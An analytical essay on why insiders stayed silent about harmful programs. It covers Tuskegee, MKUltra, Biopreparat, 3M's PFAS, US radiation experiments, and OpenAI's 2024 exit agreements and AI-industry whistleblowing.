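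Most of what the public knows about 3M's early research comes from litigation. In 1998 the lawyer Robert Bilott sued DuPont on behalf of Tennant, a West Virginia landowner whose property had been contaminated by sludge containing PFOA. In discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, Bilott obtained papers showing that DuPont and its supplier 3M had known of health and environmental effects by 1976. Based on that evidence, the EPA took action against DuPont in 2004, and the company agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.2 million on environmental projects.

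A class action against DuPont brought out old documents and also led to new research. Under the settlement, DuPont paid for an independent panel of epidemiologists, who used data from 69,000 residents and linked PFOA to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other conditions. Insiders could not have disclosed these findings earlier, because nobody had done the research. DuPont later paid about $670 million to more than 3,500 people.

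Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, analyzed 39 documents from Bilott's cases, dated 1961 to 2006. They checked each one for six strategies that tobacco and other industries are known to have used to influence science, such as suppressing unfavorable research. Suppression was the most common. For example, DuPont learned in about 1981 that two of eight babies born to exposed workers had birth defects. It moved women out of the exposed areas but told staff that it knew of no birth defects caused by the chemical there. The researchers also searched a medical database for work on PFAS toxicity published up to 2002 and found 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980. They conclude that the industry's influence was marked more by "the production of silence" than by the manufacture of doubt.

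The sample is small, and a plaintiffs' lawyer gathered it from cases against DuPont, so it is much better evidence about DuPont and PFOA than about 3M and PFOS. Gaber and colleagues also write that the companies knew of the toxicity 40 years before the public health community did. They are comparing an internal report from 1970, based on laboratory studies, with proof of disease in humans in 2011. Their review also cites animal studies from the 1980s that found liver damage and tumors, so the gap between comparable findings was shorter.

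A suit against 3M in Minnesota, similar to the one against DuPont, failed in 2009, according to Lori Swanson's *Swanson v. 3M Company*. In late 2010 Swanson sued on the state's behalf over contaminated groundwater near the company's waste sites. 3M had to hand over 27 million pages, and the parties questioned about 200 witnesses under oath, including scientists and managers who had never spoken publicly about the subject. On February 20, 2018, as the trial was about to start, 3M agreed to pay $850 million. It denied wrongdoing and said it did not believe there was a related public health issue, according to CBS News' *3M to pay $850 million to settle chemical disposal suit*. The state published its trial exhibits, which the Minnesota Attorney General's *3M Lawsuit* page lists.

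Stamps on several of the exhibits, including the memo of Guy's 1975 call, show that 3M had already handed them over in an earlier case, *Palmer v. 3M*. A protective order, which limits who may see evidence, had kept them confidential, so lawyers could have the documents for years without the public learning what was in them. Minnesota's case made more difference because the state put its evidence on the public record before settling.

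The payments have grown since then. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay more than $10 billion to public water systems, and it later agreed to pay $450 million to New Jersey (Boone, 2026, *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'*). In November 2026 it agreed to pay up to $7.35 billion over nine years to as many as 120,000 people who say that contamination from its firefighting foam made them ill. 3M admitted no liability and can cancel the deal if too few of them sign on. It stopped making PFAS altogether at the end of 2025 (MPR News, 2026, *3M to pay $7 billion to settle 'forever chemicals' firefighting foam claims*).

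## What kept the four programs quiet and what exposed them

Three of the four programs had internal critics for years before the public heard anything. They mostly complained to the people running the programs, who ignored them, lectured them or, at the CIA, stopped the worst of the work and kept quiet about it. Biopreparat had no known complaint from inside until Vladimir Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris.

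| | Tuskegee | MKUltra | Biopreparat | 3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1932–1972 | 1953 to the late 1960s; files destroyed in 1973 | 1970s–1992 | 1975 (PFOS matched to blood samples) to 2000 (phase-out announced) |
| Number who knew | Unknown; any reader of 13 journal articles could have | Two people in Gottlieb's division knew the whole in 1963; most of the 185 outside researchers did not know who paid them | 25,000–32,000 staff; at one institute, 30 of 4,200 officially knew the work was for weapons | Unknown; some chemists, managers and lawyers from the 1970s on |
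| Type of secrecy | None toward doctors; deception of the men | Classification, compartmentalization, front foundations | State secrecy, KGB control, two cover stories | Trade confidentiality, lawyers' stamps, advice not to put concerns in writing |
| Known objections | Gibson (1955), Schatz (1965), Buxtun (1966 and 1968), a minority at the 1969 meeting | General counsel after Olson's death; medical office; inspector general (1963) | None formally; one engineer asked to leave | Reiner (1988), a committee of scientists (1998), Purdy (1999) |
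| What happened to objectors | Colleagues warned Gibson about his career; Schatz got no answer; Buxtun got a lecture but kept his job | No known punishment; Gottlieb's unit shut out the medical office | By Alibek's account, the KGB watched the engineer, who later drowned | The company did not act on Reiner's complaint; Purdy stayed until 2000 |
| Route of exposure | Buxtun gave documents to the Associated Press (1972) | A newspaper story on other CIA abuses (1974), federal inquiries (1975), a records request (1977) | Pasechnik's defection (1989), inspections (1991), Alibek's defection and Russia's admission (1992) | 3M's notice to the EPA (1998), Purdy's letter (1999), then lawsuits |

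Outright punishment was rarer in these four programs than the research on whistleblowing would suggest. As far as the documents show, nobody at the Public Health Service, the CIA or 3M lost a job for objecting, though Kris Hansen lost control of her research at 3M after reporting results that executives disliked. The organizations usually did nothing in response to objections, which took little effort and left each critic unaware of the others, as Schatz was of Gibson. Objectors who fared worse may have left no record, especially in the Soviet Union.

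The counts of people who knew about each program are unreliable. Staff totals include clerks and cleaners who knew nothing, and they omit outsiders who read about a program in a medical journal. The CIA's figure of two people is the most exact of the four, but it covers only one division in one year.

### Scoring the five explanations

In the scores below, "strong" means that documents or several witnesses support an explanation, "some" means that it fits particular people or rests on a single witness, and "little" means that there is almost no evidence for it. These scores are judgments, and another reader of the same documents might move several of them by one step.

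| Explanation for silence | Tuskegee | MKUltra | Biopreparat | 3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders saw nothing wrong | Strong | Some | Strong | Some |
| They thought speaking was useless | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| They feared the consequences | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| Secrecy stopped them | Little | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Loyalty held them back | Some | Some | Some | Little |

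Failure to see a wrong is the best-supported explanation overall. It fits the doctors who read about Tuskegee for 36 years and the Soviet scientists who believed the United States was making the same weapons. At 3M it fits Hansen, whom executives reassured, but not Purdy. At the CIA it fits the outside scientists, who had nothing alarming to look at, but not the inspector general, who knew some of the work was unethical.

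Fear is easy to document in a few people, such as Buxtun's supervisor and Gibson. For Biopreparat, the best account of it comes from Alibek alone. The CIA may score low mainly because so few of the files survive, not because its staff were less afraid.

Futility is the hardest explanation to score because people who stay silent for that reason leave no written complaint. Reiner and Purdy had good reason to think that internal reports had no effect, but they reported anyway. The Biopreparat score is inferred from the fact that insiders had no one independent to tell. Loyalty appears in Eunice Rivers's attachment to the Tuskegee families, in Helms's wish to spare people who had helped the CIA, and in Alibek's sense of duty. Little of the 3M evidence concerns loyalty, but most of that evidence comes from lawsuits, and lawyers seeking damages had little reason to ask about loyalty.

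### Whether secrecy was the main cause

The most open of the four programs, the Tuskegee study, lasted the longest. It ran for 40 years, while the CIA's drug tests stayed hidden for about 22 and Biopreparat operated for roughly 15 before Pasechnik defected. This is evidence against secrecy as the main cause of silence, though people usually explain such programs by saying that insiders had sworn not to speak or did not know enough. The gap narrows if the count for Tuskegee starts in 1947, when penicillin was becoming the standard treatment, which gives 25 years, as long as 3M took to go from matching PFOS to giving it up.

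Objections could also fail when the research was not secret, as with the Tuskegee study. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen describes a little-known attempt to publicize objections to it. A group of Black professionals that included Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee, wrote an editorial denouncing the study and sent it to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Neither newspaper acted on it.

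We cannot conclude from four exposed programs that secrecy is weak, because programs that stayed secret could not be included. Even in these four, secrecy kept the CIA's doctors away from Gottlieb's experiments and 3M's animal studies away from Hansen, so people with the skill to object lacked the facts.

Secrecy among insiders ranged from almost none at Tuskegee to nearly total in Biopreparat, but all four programs hid the facts from the people at risk. The Tuskegee men, the people George White drugged, the residents of Sverdlovsk and the public with PFOS in its blood all lacked information that would have made them complain. Victims who know the facts don't need persuading that something is wrong, so keeping them uninformed may protect a program better than silencing its staff. Four cases are enough to suggest this but not to establish it, and a fifth offers a check.

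### The US human radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for its civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), injected 18 people with plutonium. According to High Country News' *Tiny reporter at a small paper writes a big story*, the aim was to help set safety standards for nuclear workers, and the patients had not given informed consent.

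The AEC took over on January 1, 1947, and had to decide what to do with the results. Hymer Friedell, a senior medical officer of the Manhattan Project, had just recommended releasing one report because it revealed nothing that the security rules protected. In February an AEC declassification officer overruled him. The officer found no record of consent and warned that the report exposed the doctors and the government to "a devastating lawsuit," according to the *ACHRE Report* (1995) of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a panel that President Clinton set up.

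That April, Colonel O. G. Haywood sent an instruction to H. A. Fidler, the AEC's declassification chief. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reports that officials were to withhold and mark secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." Fidler's staff at first applied this even to routine health checks on plant workers, according to a memo the advisory committee found. A colonel then told them it covered only experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a person's body.

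Some of the scientists were willing to publish. In July 1947 the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory asked again about releasing the plutonium reports. She said the laboratory's biology and health directors, one of whom had co-written the Chicago report, thought release would not harm the national interest. The AEC refused because the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

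The AEC's leaders had some concern for the ethics. In 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that research on patients must offer some hope of helping them, and by November he was also asking for "informed consent in writing." But the AEC applied the same conditions when deciding which old secret experiments to declassify. The earlier plutonium injections met none of them, so they stayed secret. The advisory committee saw this as the link between the AEC's ethical rules and its concealment. The CIA's 1963 review had a similar effect.

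Secrecy was much looser after about 1950, which makes these experiments a good test of whether it kept insiders quiet. The advisory committee found very few cases after that date in which officials classified the existence of radiation research on people. Medical journals and even the popular press reported some of the experiments at the time. By 1955 less than 5% of the AEC's medical program was classified, according to a letter in the committee's files.

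Officials still hid some facts. They used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants, and Deseret News reports that they called tests of milk and urine downwind of bomb tests "nutritional studies." They also tried to suppress a finding that radiation limits for government workers had been too lax, fearing "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees." The public could not get the main report on the plutonium injections until 1971.

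It is hard to know what individual insiders thought. The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's records, could find only fragments of the files of the branches that reviewed this research for release. In a 1950 letter, an AEC official denied that such experiments existed. When the letter came to light, Jonathan Moreno of the advisory committee's staff said the official had either been misinformed or was covering up. "We don't know who knew what," he told The Harvard Crimson. One objection succeeded in Cincinnati, where a report by junior faculty members immediately halted radiation experiments, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Wilson Memorandum*, a 1953 Pentagon policy on human subjects. The city's media almost completely ignored the findings, trusting the researchers' denials over the junior faculty.

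### Three disclosures that changed little

The plutonium story became public in 1976 but had little effect for 17 years. Puchalla (1994) traces the press coverage in *Radiation Redux*, an article for the *American Journalism Review*. Arthur Kranish found a passage about the injections in a study done for the AEC and printed it in his small newsletter, *Science Trends*. *Newsweek* and a news agency followed up, and then coverage stopped. In 1981, after 18 months of work on government documents, Howard Rosenberg reported in *Mother Jones* that at least 89 cancer patients at a clinic in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had received large doses of radiation in experiments for NASA, many without informed consent. Congress held a hearing, and a subcommittee concluded that the doctors could not be held responsible.

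The fullest disclosure came in October 1986, when Representative Edward Markey released *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a 95-page staff report by the House Energy Conservation and Power Subcommittee. It used the Energy Department's own documents to describe 31 experiments on about 695 people. In a letter to the energy secretary, Markey asked the department to find the surviving subjects, check them for radiation-related disease and compensate them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Exposure Tests Used Humans*. But Time's *Fallout from nasty secrets* later described the department as "less than forthcoming." *The New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* ran short news agency stories about the report on inside pages, and *The Washington Post* ran nothing.

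The people Puchalla interviewed gave several reasons. Some blamed the Cold War, when officials could discourage a story by mentioning national security. Others said that reporters distrusted Markey as a publicity seeker. The report also had to compete with congressional elections and a superpower summit. Markey said that reporters ask the responsible agency whether it will act and drop the story if the answer is no. This would apply to almost any program, because the responsible agency usually has something to lose.

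### Eileen Welsome and the names

In 1987 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, noticed a footnote about the plutonium experiment while researching a waste dump. Her editor called it a great story but said the paper had hired her to cover neighborhoods, so she began working on it in her own time. The Energy Department answered her first records request with three thin documents. The files identified patients only by codes, and Welsome set out to learn who they were.

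One document mentioned a letter to the doctor of patient "Cal-3" in the small town of Italy, Texas. According to High Country News, Welsome telephoned the city hall, and officials directed her to the family of Elmer Allen, a railroad porter. Doctors had injected Allen with plutonium in 1947 and amputated his left leg, believing he had bone cancer. He had died in 1991, the year before she called. At some point Allen had said, correctly, that he received a plutonium injection in a secret experiment, and was declared paranoid, according to The Seattle Times' *Traced* (1993).

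Welsome's series ran for three days from November 15, 1993, and named five of the 18 patients. At first it had little more effect than the earlier disclosures. *The New York Times* ran an agency story on page 30, and Welsome began to doubt that the subject was as big as she had thought. Then the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, learned of the series from her chief of staff. She was already planning to announce the release of many old documents, and at a press conference on December 7 she briefly mentioned the plutonium experiment. The *Tribune*'s Washington correspondent kept asking about it, other reporters took notice, and within days the story was on front pages.

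The names gave O'Leary and the newspapers identifiable people with angry relatives, which the earlier reports had lacked. They were not the only cause, because the Cold War had ended and O'Leary, unlike her predecessors, wanted to open the files. Robert Alvarez, who had brought the experiments to Congress in the 1980s, told Puchalla that the press takes up an issue only after a prominent figure has made it legitimate. At Tuskegee, however, the front-page coverage came before the senators got involved. In both cases the facts had been in print for years before they reached both someone with power over the program and the victims or their families.

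The Los Angeles Times (1995) reports that the advisory committee recommended an apology and payments to subjects from whom officials had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or liability, and to some who were harmed without any prospect of benefit. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's conclusion that the physical harm from the radiation was probably less than the harm that secrecy and later dishonesty did to individuals, communities and the government.

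### How long a large secret should last

A common objection to stories of long-hidden programs is that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a formula in order to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could not have stayed hidden. Suppose *N* people know a secret and each leaks it with probability *p* in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula Darley and Latané used for bystanders. Grimes treats exposure as a random event that arrives at this average rate, so the chance of exposure by year *t* is

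*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ))

Grimes estimated *p* from three public scandals: Tuskegee, unsound forensic work at the FBI, and the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal broke, and solved for *p*. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gives the lowest value, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million people. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives almost the same value. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives a value 60 times higher.

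| People who know | Yearly chance that one person leaks | Chance of a leak in any year | Chance of exposure within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ (PRISM) | 0.41% | 4.0% |
| 30,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ (PRISM) | 11.5% | 68.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ (FBI) | 21.7% | 88.6% |

Grimes chose the lowest value to favor the conspirators. But the first and last rows differ only in the scandal used to estimate *p*, and the result changes from 4% to 89%.

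The original paper also contained a mathematical error, which Robbins (2017) pointed out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. For a group that shrinks as members die, the paper's curves rose and then fell, implying that an exposed secret could become secret again. In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the product of time and yearly rate with an integral of the rate over time. The version above assumes a constant group, so the correction does not affect it. A smaller problem is that the formula still never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know, because a yearly probability cannot exceed 1.

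The choice of *N* matters far more. Grimes counted the agency's entire staff for PRISM, and for Tuskegee he used a modern figure for the whole Public Health Service. Robbins objected that the true number for PRISM might be hundreds or even tens. Grimes argues that a large *N* lowers *p* and so favors the conspirators. That works for estimating *p*, but anyone applying the formula to another program must decide who counts as knowing. For Biopreparat, counting 30,000 people over the 15 years before Pasechnik's defection gives an 82% chance of exposure. If only people with the weapons clearance count, and their share at Vector (30 of 4,200) held everywhere, about 214 people knew, and the chance falls to 1%.

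The formula also assumes that people leak independently of one another, an assumption Grimes kept in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The smoke experiment is evidence against this assumption, as it was against the bystander formula. Dependence can also lead people to speak at the same time, as CIA employees did after Schlesinger's order.

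Hagen also objects that the three scandals cannot show how often secrets get out, because the selection problem applies to them. Hagen adds that Tuskegee should not be among the three, since its doctors published their results and Buxtun had no secret to leak.

Grimes also assumes that a single leak ends a conspiracy, which Buxtun's years of unheeded complaints contradict. As Hagen notes, Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, had alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to its data, and two of the agency's own employees had also spoken out before Snowden came forward with documents. By Grimes's assumption, the plutonium experiment should have stopped being secret in 1976. His formula comes closer to estimating how soon somebody talks, and it has no term for whether anyone able to act will listen. Getting such people to listen was often the harder part in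 the historical programs.

### Thirty people who spoke

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied people who did get a hearing, to advise governments on designing a reporting office for the AI industry. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. Where the facts were unclear, they gave a range whose lower figure counts only confirmed cases.

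Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four received death threats. Speaking damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. The retaliation rate is well above that among federal whistleblowers. Some of the gap probably comes from how Beri and Baker chose their cases, because whistleblowers whose employers fired or threatened them make better news stories and are more likely to end up on a list.

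Half of the 30 made their first report inside the organization and half outside it. By the last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Buxtun and Purdy also reported inside first and then went outside. The even split at the start is probably unusual, since only about a fifth of the federal employees who reported to someone with authority ever went outside their agency. Employees seldom become famous when a manager fixes the problem after an internal report.

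At least 87% of the whistleblowers had some moral motive, and at least a third also held a grudge. Because people like to describe themselves as principled, Beri and Baker compared accounts from several sources. An earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found that the leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Even so, motives reconstructed from press coverage of celebrated people deserve some suspicion. Colleagues who kept quiet may also have had moral motives, so these may not be what set the whistleblowers apart.

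The larger problem, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that every case in their sample ended in a successful report. They looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent but found too little to publish, so their figures on deterrents come only from people who reported anyway. Social pressure was present in at least 47% of cases, fear of retaliation in at least 43%, and doubt that anyone would act in at least 40%. Fear of legal consequences, the deterrent closest to formal secrecy, was present in at least 17%, but the evidence was unclear in another 43%, so the true share could be as high as 60%.

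## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Insiders who stay silent for fear of breaking a contract may be unable to say so, because the contract may also require them to keep its terms secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it and never to reveal the terms of that promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

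### What the documents required

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a kind of equity that gives the holder a claim on future profits. The units vested, or gradually became the employee's own, over four years. People at young technology companies usually assume that vested equity, like salary already paid, cannot be taken back. But under the operating agreement of Aestas (2023), a holding company for OpenAI's equity, a departing member would lose every unit unless they signed a general release of claims within 60 days.

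A general release is normally a promise not to sue. Aestas could insist on wording it found acceptable, however, and the release that OpenAI gave to leavers went much further. In one version, OpenAI (2024) included these terms:

| Clause | Requirement | Consequence for the person leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee signs in return for keeping vested units | OpenAI gave nothing the person had not already earned |
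| 10 | Keep the terms secret "now and forever" | The person could tell only a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close family, and was liable if any of them talked |
| 11 | Pay damages for a breach | OpenAI could also recover the equity and its legal fees |
| 12 | Keep "proprietary information" secret | This included policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies" |
| 14 | Make no disparaging or derogatory statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation | The ban had no end date and no exception for true statements |
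| 20 | Take disputes to private arbitration | A judge and jury would not hear the case |
| 24 | Sign within seven days | Aestas's own agreement allowed 60 |

Clause 14 also protected OpenAI's executives, directors, employees and investors from criticism. It made exceptions for certain labor rights and legal orders, and other clauses allowed staff to give information to government agencies. But a former researcher who argued in public that a new product was unsafe, even using only published facts, could lose their equity.

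Clause 10 kept the other clauses secret. Someone who had signed could not tell a friend considering a job at OpenAI about them, or explain to a reporter why they had no comment. Outsiders therefore could not know whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had agreed not to make any. Former employees could not easily find out how many others had signed.

The secrecy could outlast the ban on criticism. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email in 2024 releasing him from the non-disparagement clause. He wanted to say so publicly but noticed that he was still bound not to reveal that the clause had existed. He said nothing until he had asked for and received the company's permission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his account in *OpenAI #8* (2024), a commentary on the affair.

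### How the terms came out

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AI smarter than humans. In 2023, he had told the chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI should "pivot to safety." By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed.

Kokotajlo's equity was worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak up later mattered more. He told OpenAI that he could not sign the exit agreement because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision. Because he had not signed, he could say publicly what he had given up and why.

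Most insiders in the historical programs already knew what they might disclose when they weighed the consequences. Employees leaving OpenAI had to decide within days whether to risk a large amount of money to keep the right to make criticisms they might never want to make. Someone who would speak out about a serious danger might still sign the agreement, and would then have much more to lose by speaking if a danger appeared later.

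In May, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike resigned. They had jointly led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Leike's first public message was only "I resigned," and people began to speculate about what had happened. On May 17, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), a Vox article, described the exit terms and Kokotajlo's refusal. OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this to be a change of policy. Asked whether it was, a spokesperson said the statement "reflects reality."

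Altman apologized the next day. He wrote that the provision on canceling equity should never have been in any document, that OpenAI had never used it, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On May 22 Vox published documents that made these statements harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter that required a departing employee to sign a release or lose the units. In April 2023 Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, which contained the cancellation clause. His signature does not prove that he read the clause, and the excerpt that mentions the release does not mention criticism. But his apology was about the power to cancel equity, which that agreement stated explicitly.

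Emails that Vox obtained show how OpenAI handled its exit agreements in practice. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the employee had to sign the release within seven days. Another representative told a second departing employee that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that the company was doing things "by the book." A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual."

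Most former employees gave in. One hired a lawyer instead and received a different threat. OpenAI's units did not trade on a stock market, so holders could sell them only in occasional sales the company arranged. The new documents barred anyone who did not sign from these sales. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it had taken nobody's equity, even though people who refused to sign could not sell theirs.

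### What OpenAI changed

According to CNBC (2024), OpenAI told former staff in a May 23 memo that it had not canceled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. OpenAI also promised to remove such terms from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees.

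Piper later said she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 but had not received the email, apart from people with mutual agreements. Those people included Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead its rival Anthropic. People who had signed before 2019 sometimes had to ask for a release.

The legal effect was less clear. In some emails, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and under the agreement's terms, the parties could change it only in a signed document. OpenAI also kept control over sales of units. It told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it did not expect this to change. But CNBC reported that in at least two sales, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of units, while current staff could sell up to $10 million.

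### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, lost his job in April 2024. In a podcast interview that Mowshowitz summarizes, he said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and methods from spies, especially Chinese ones. By his account, he sent the memo to the board after a serious security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

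The company later searched his communications and questioned him about his loyalty. It then dismissed him for leaking, because he had shared a planning document with outside researchers six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts and that the one line OpenAI objected to, about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, matched the company's public statements. He also says OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of giving him another warning.

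In July 2024, an OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company had dealt with the security incident and told its board about it before he joined.

Both sides agree that he raised security concerns and that OpenAI accused him of leaking, but they disagree about whether the memo led to his firing. Even by his account, the memo was not the only reason, because it led OpenAI to fire him for leaking instead of just warning him. No court has tested either version. If his is right, OpenAI punished an employee for taking a concern to its own board, where internal reports are supposed to end up.

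OpenAI offered him nearly $1 million in equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. The equity had not quite vested, so in his case the company was at least offering something he did not already own.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, who was at Google DeepMind, signed by name but explained that he had nothing to warn about and wanted to establish the principle. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

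1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements against criticism about risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protected trade secrets.
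4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it covers illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the example of OpenAI's published framework for testing its models for dangerous abilities. If commercial pressure left the testers too little time, the company would break its promise but perhaps not the law, and an employee who noticed could report it only to the company.

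Richard Purdy was better placed at 3M, which had a legal duty to report substantial risks. Hilton's example has limits, since a broken safety promise may be unlawful if it misled investors or customers. But even then, an employee could report the danger only indirectly, and would need legal advice to know whether the case qualified.

The letter contained few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo made only one in the accompanying press coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. The signatories may have had little to reveal, or their confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI had not withdrawn, may have stopped them from saying more.

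Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and worked at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed the exit release. Barnes recalled that the risk of a financial penalty had never affected any decision about what to say, and had not imagined that the non-disparagement clause covered reasonable, factual criticism. In Barnes's account, the stronger restraints were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to appear neutral. Barnes no longer held any OpenAI equity, having sold it the year before, so others may have felt more pressure. Still, former staff made few detailed allegations after OpenAI withdrew the non-disparagement terms, which fits Barnes's account better than the idea that those terms were the main reason people stayed quiet.

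### The argument over employees' judgment

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called the letter a serious error. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection is necessary, but he thought the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal confidential information on their own judgment, and that information from a leading AI company could be dangerous in itself. He also argued that companies had long tolerated public warnings about AI from their own staff because those staff kept secrets, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if that trust broke down.

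The letter is more restrictive than Achiam suggests. It accepts that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate internal or official process exists, they should use it first. But it does not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, so in practice each employee would make that decision.

A large staff makes both needed warnings and harmful disclosures more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous secret must come out. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

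Achiam's argument about trust is weaker. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues there had invited her into discussions of product launches, knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is one person's experience at one company, but it shows that trust can coexist with a willingness to delay launches. Achiam's description of a tolerant industry is also hard to reconcile with exit papers that had banned criticism for years, and with four colleagues who would not sign the letter by name. His objection does not apply to the first principle, because a person can criticize a company without revealing any secret.

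Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but thinks the fourth goes too far. He would prefer a regulator that could receive secrets in confidence, though such a body could also neglect a warning without the public finding out. Without one, he thinks people facing an extreme danger should break the rules and accept the consequences. That protects secrets from rash disclosures, but it leaves the individual to face all the consequences, which few insiders in the historical programs were willing to do.

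### The complaint to the SEC and later evidence

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can pay people whose tips lead to large penalties. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators by making them give up such payments and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. The exit release that Vox published supports part of this, because it required staff to waive money from claims that agencies pursued on their behalf, but it expressly allowed them to give agencies information. Other OpenAI contracts may have been stricter. The SEC seldom confirms its investigations, and no public penalty followed that year.

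OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns, and some former employees have since criticized the company openly. Fortune (2025) reported that 12 of them asked a federal judge in April 2025 to let them support part of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Their brief accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. The old exit terms no longer kept at least these 12 from criticizing OpenAI publicly.

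There is much less evidence about exit agreements at other AI companies in 2025 and 2026. Employees who had signed a clause like OpenAI's clause 10 would breach it by reporting it, so the lack of reports does not show that such terms have disappeared.

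## Dismissals, resignations and public warnings at AI companies in 2026

In 2026, far more AI company employees publicly warned about their industry than insiders had in any of the four historical programs. In July, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published after OpenAI dismissed them, that 394 of the signers were OpenAI staff. Only four current OpenAI employees had signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, all anonymously.

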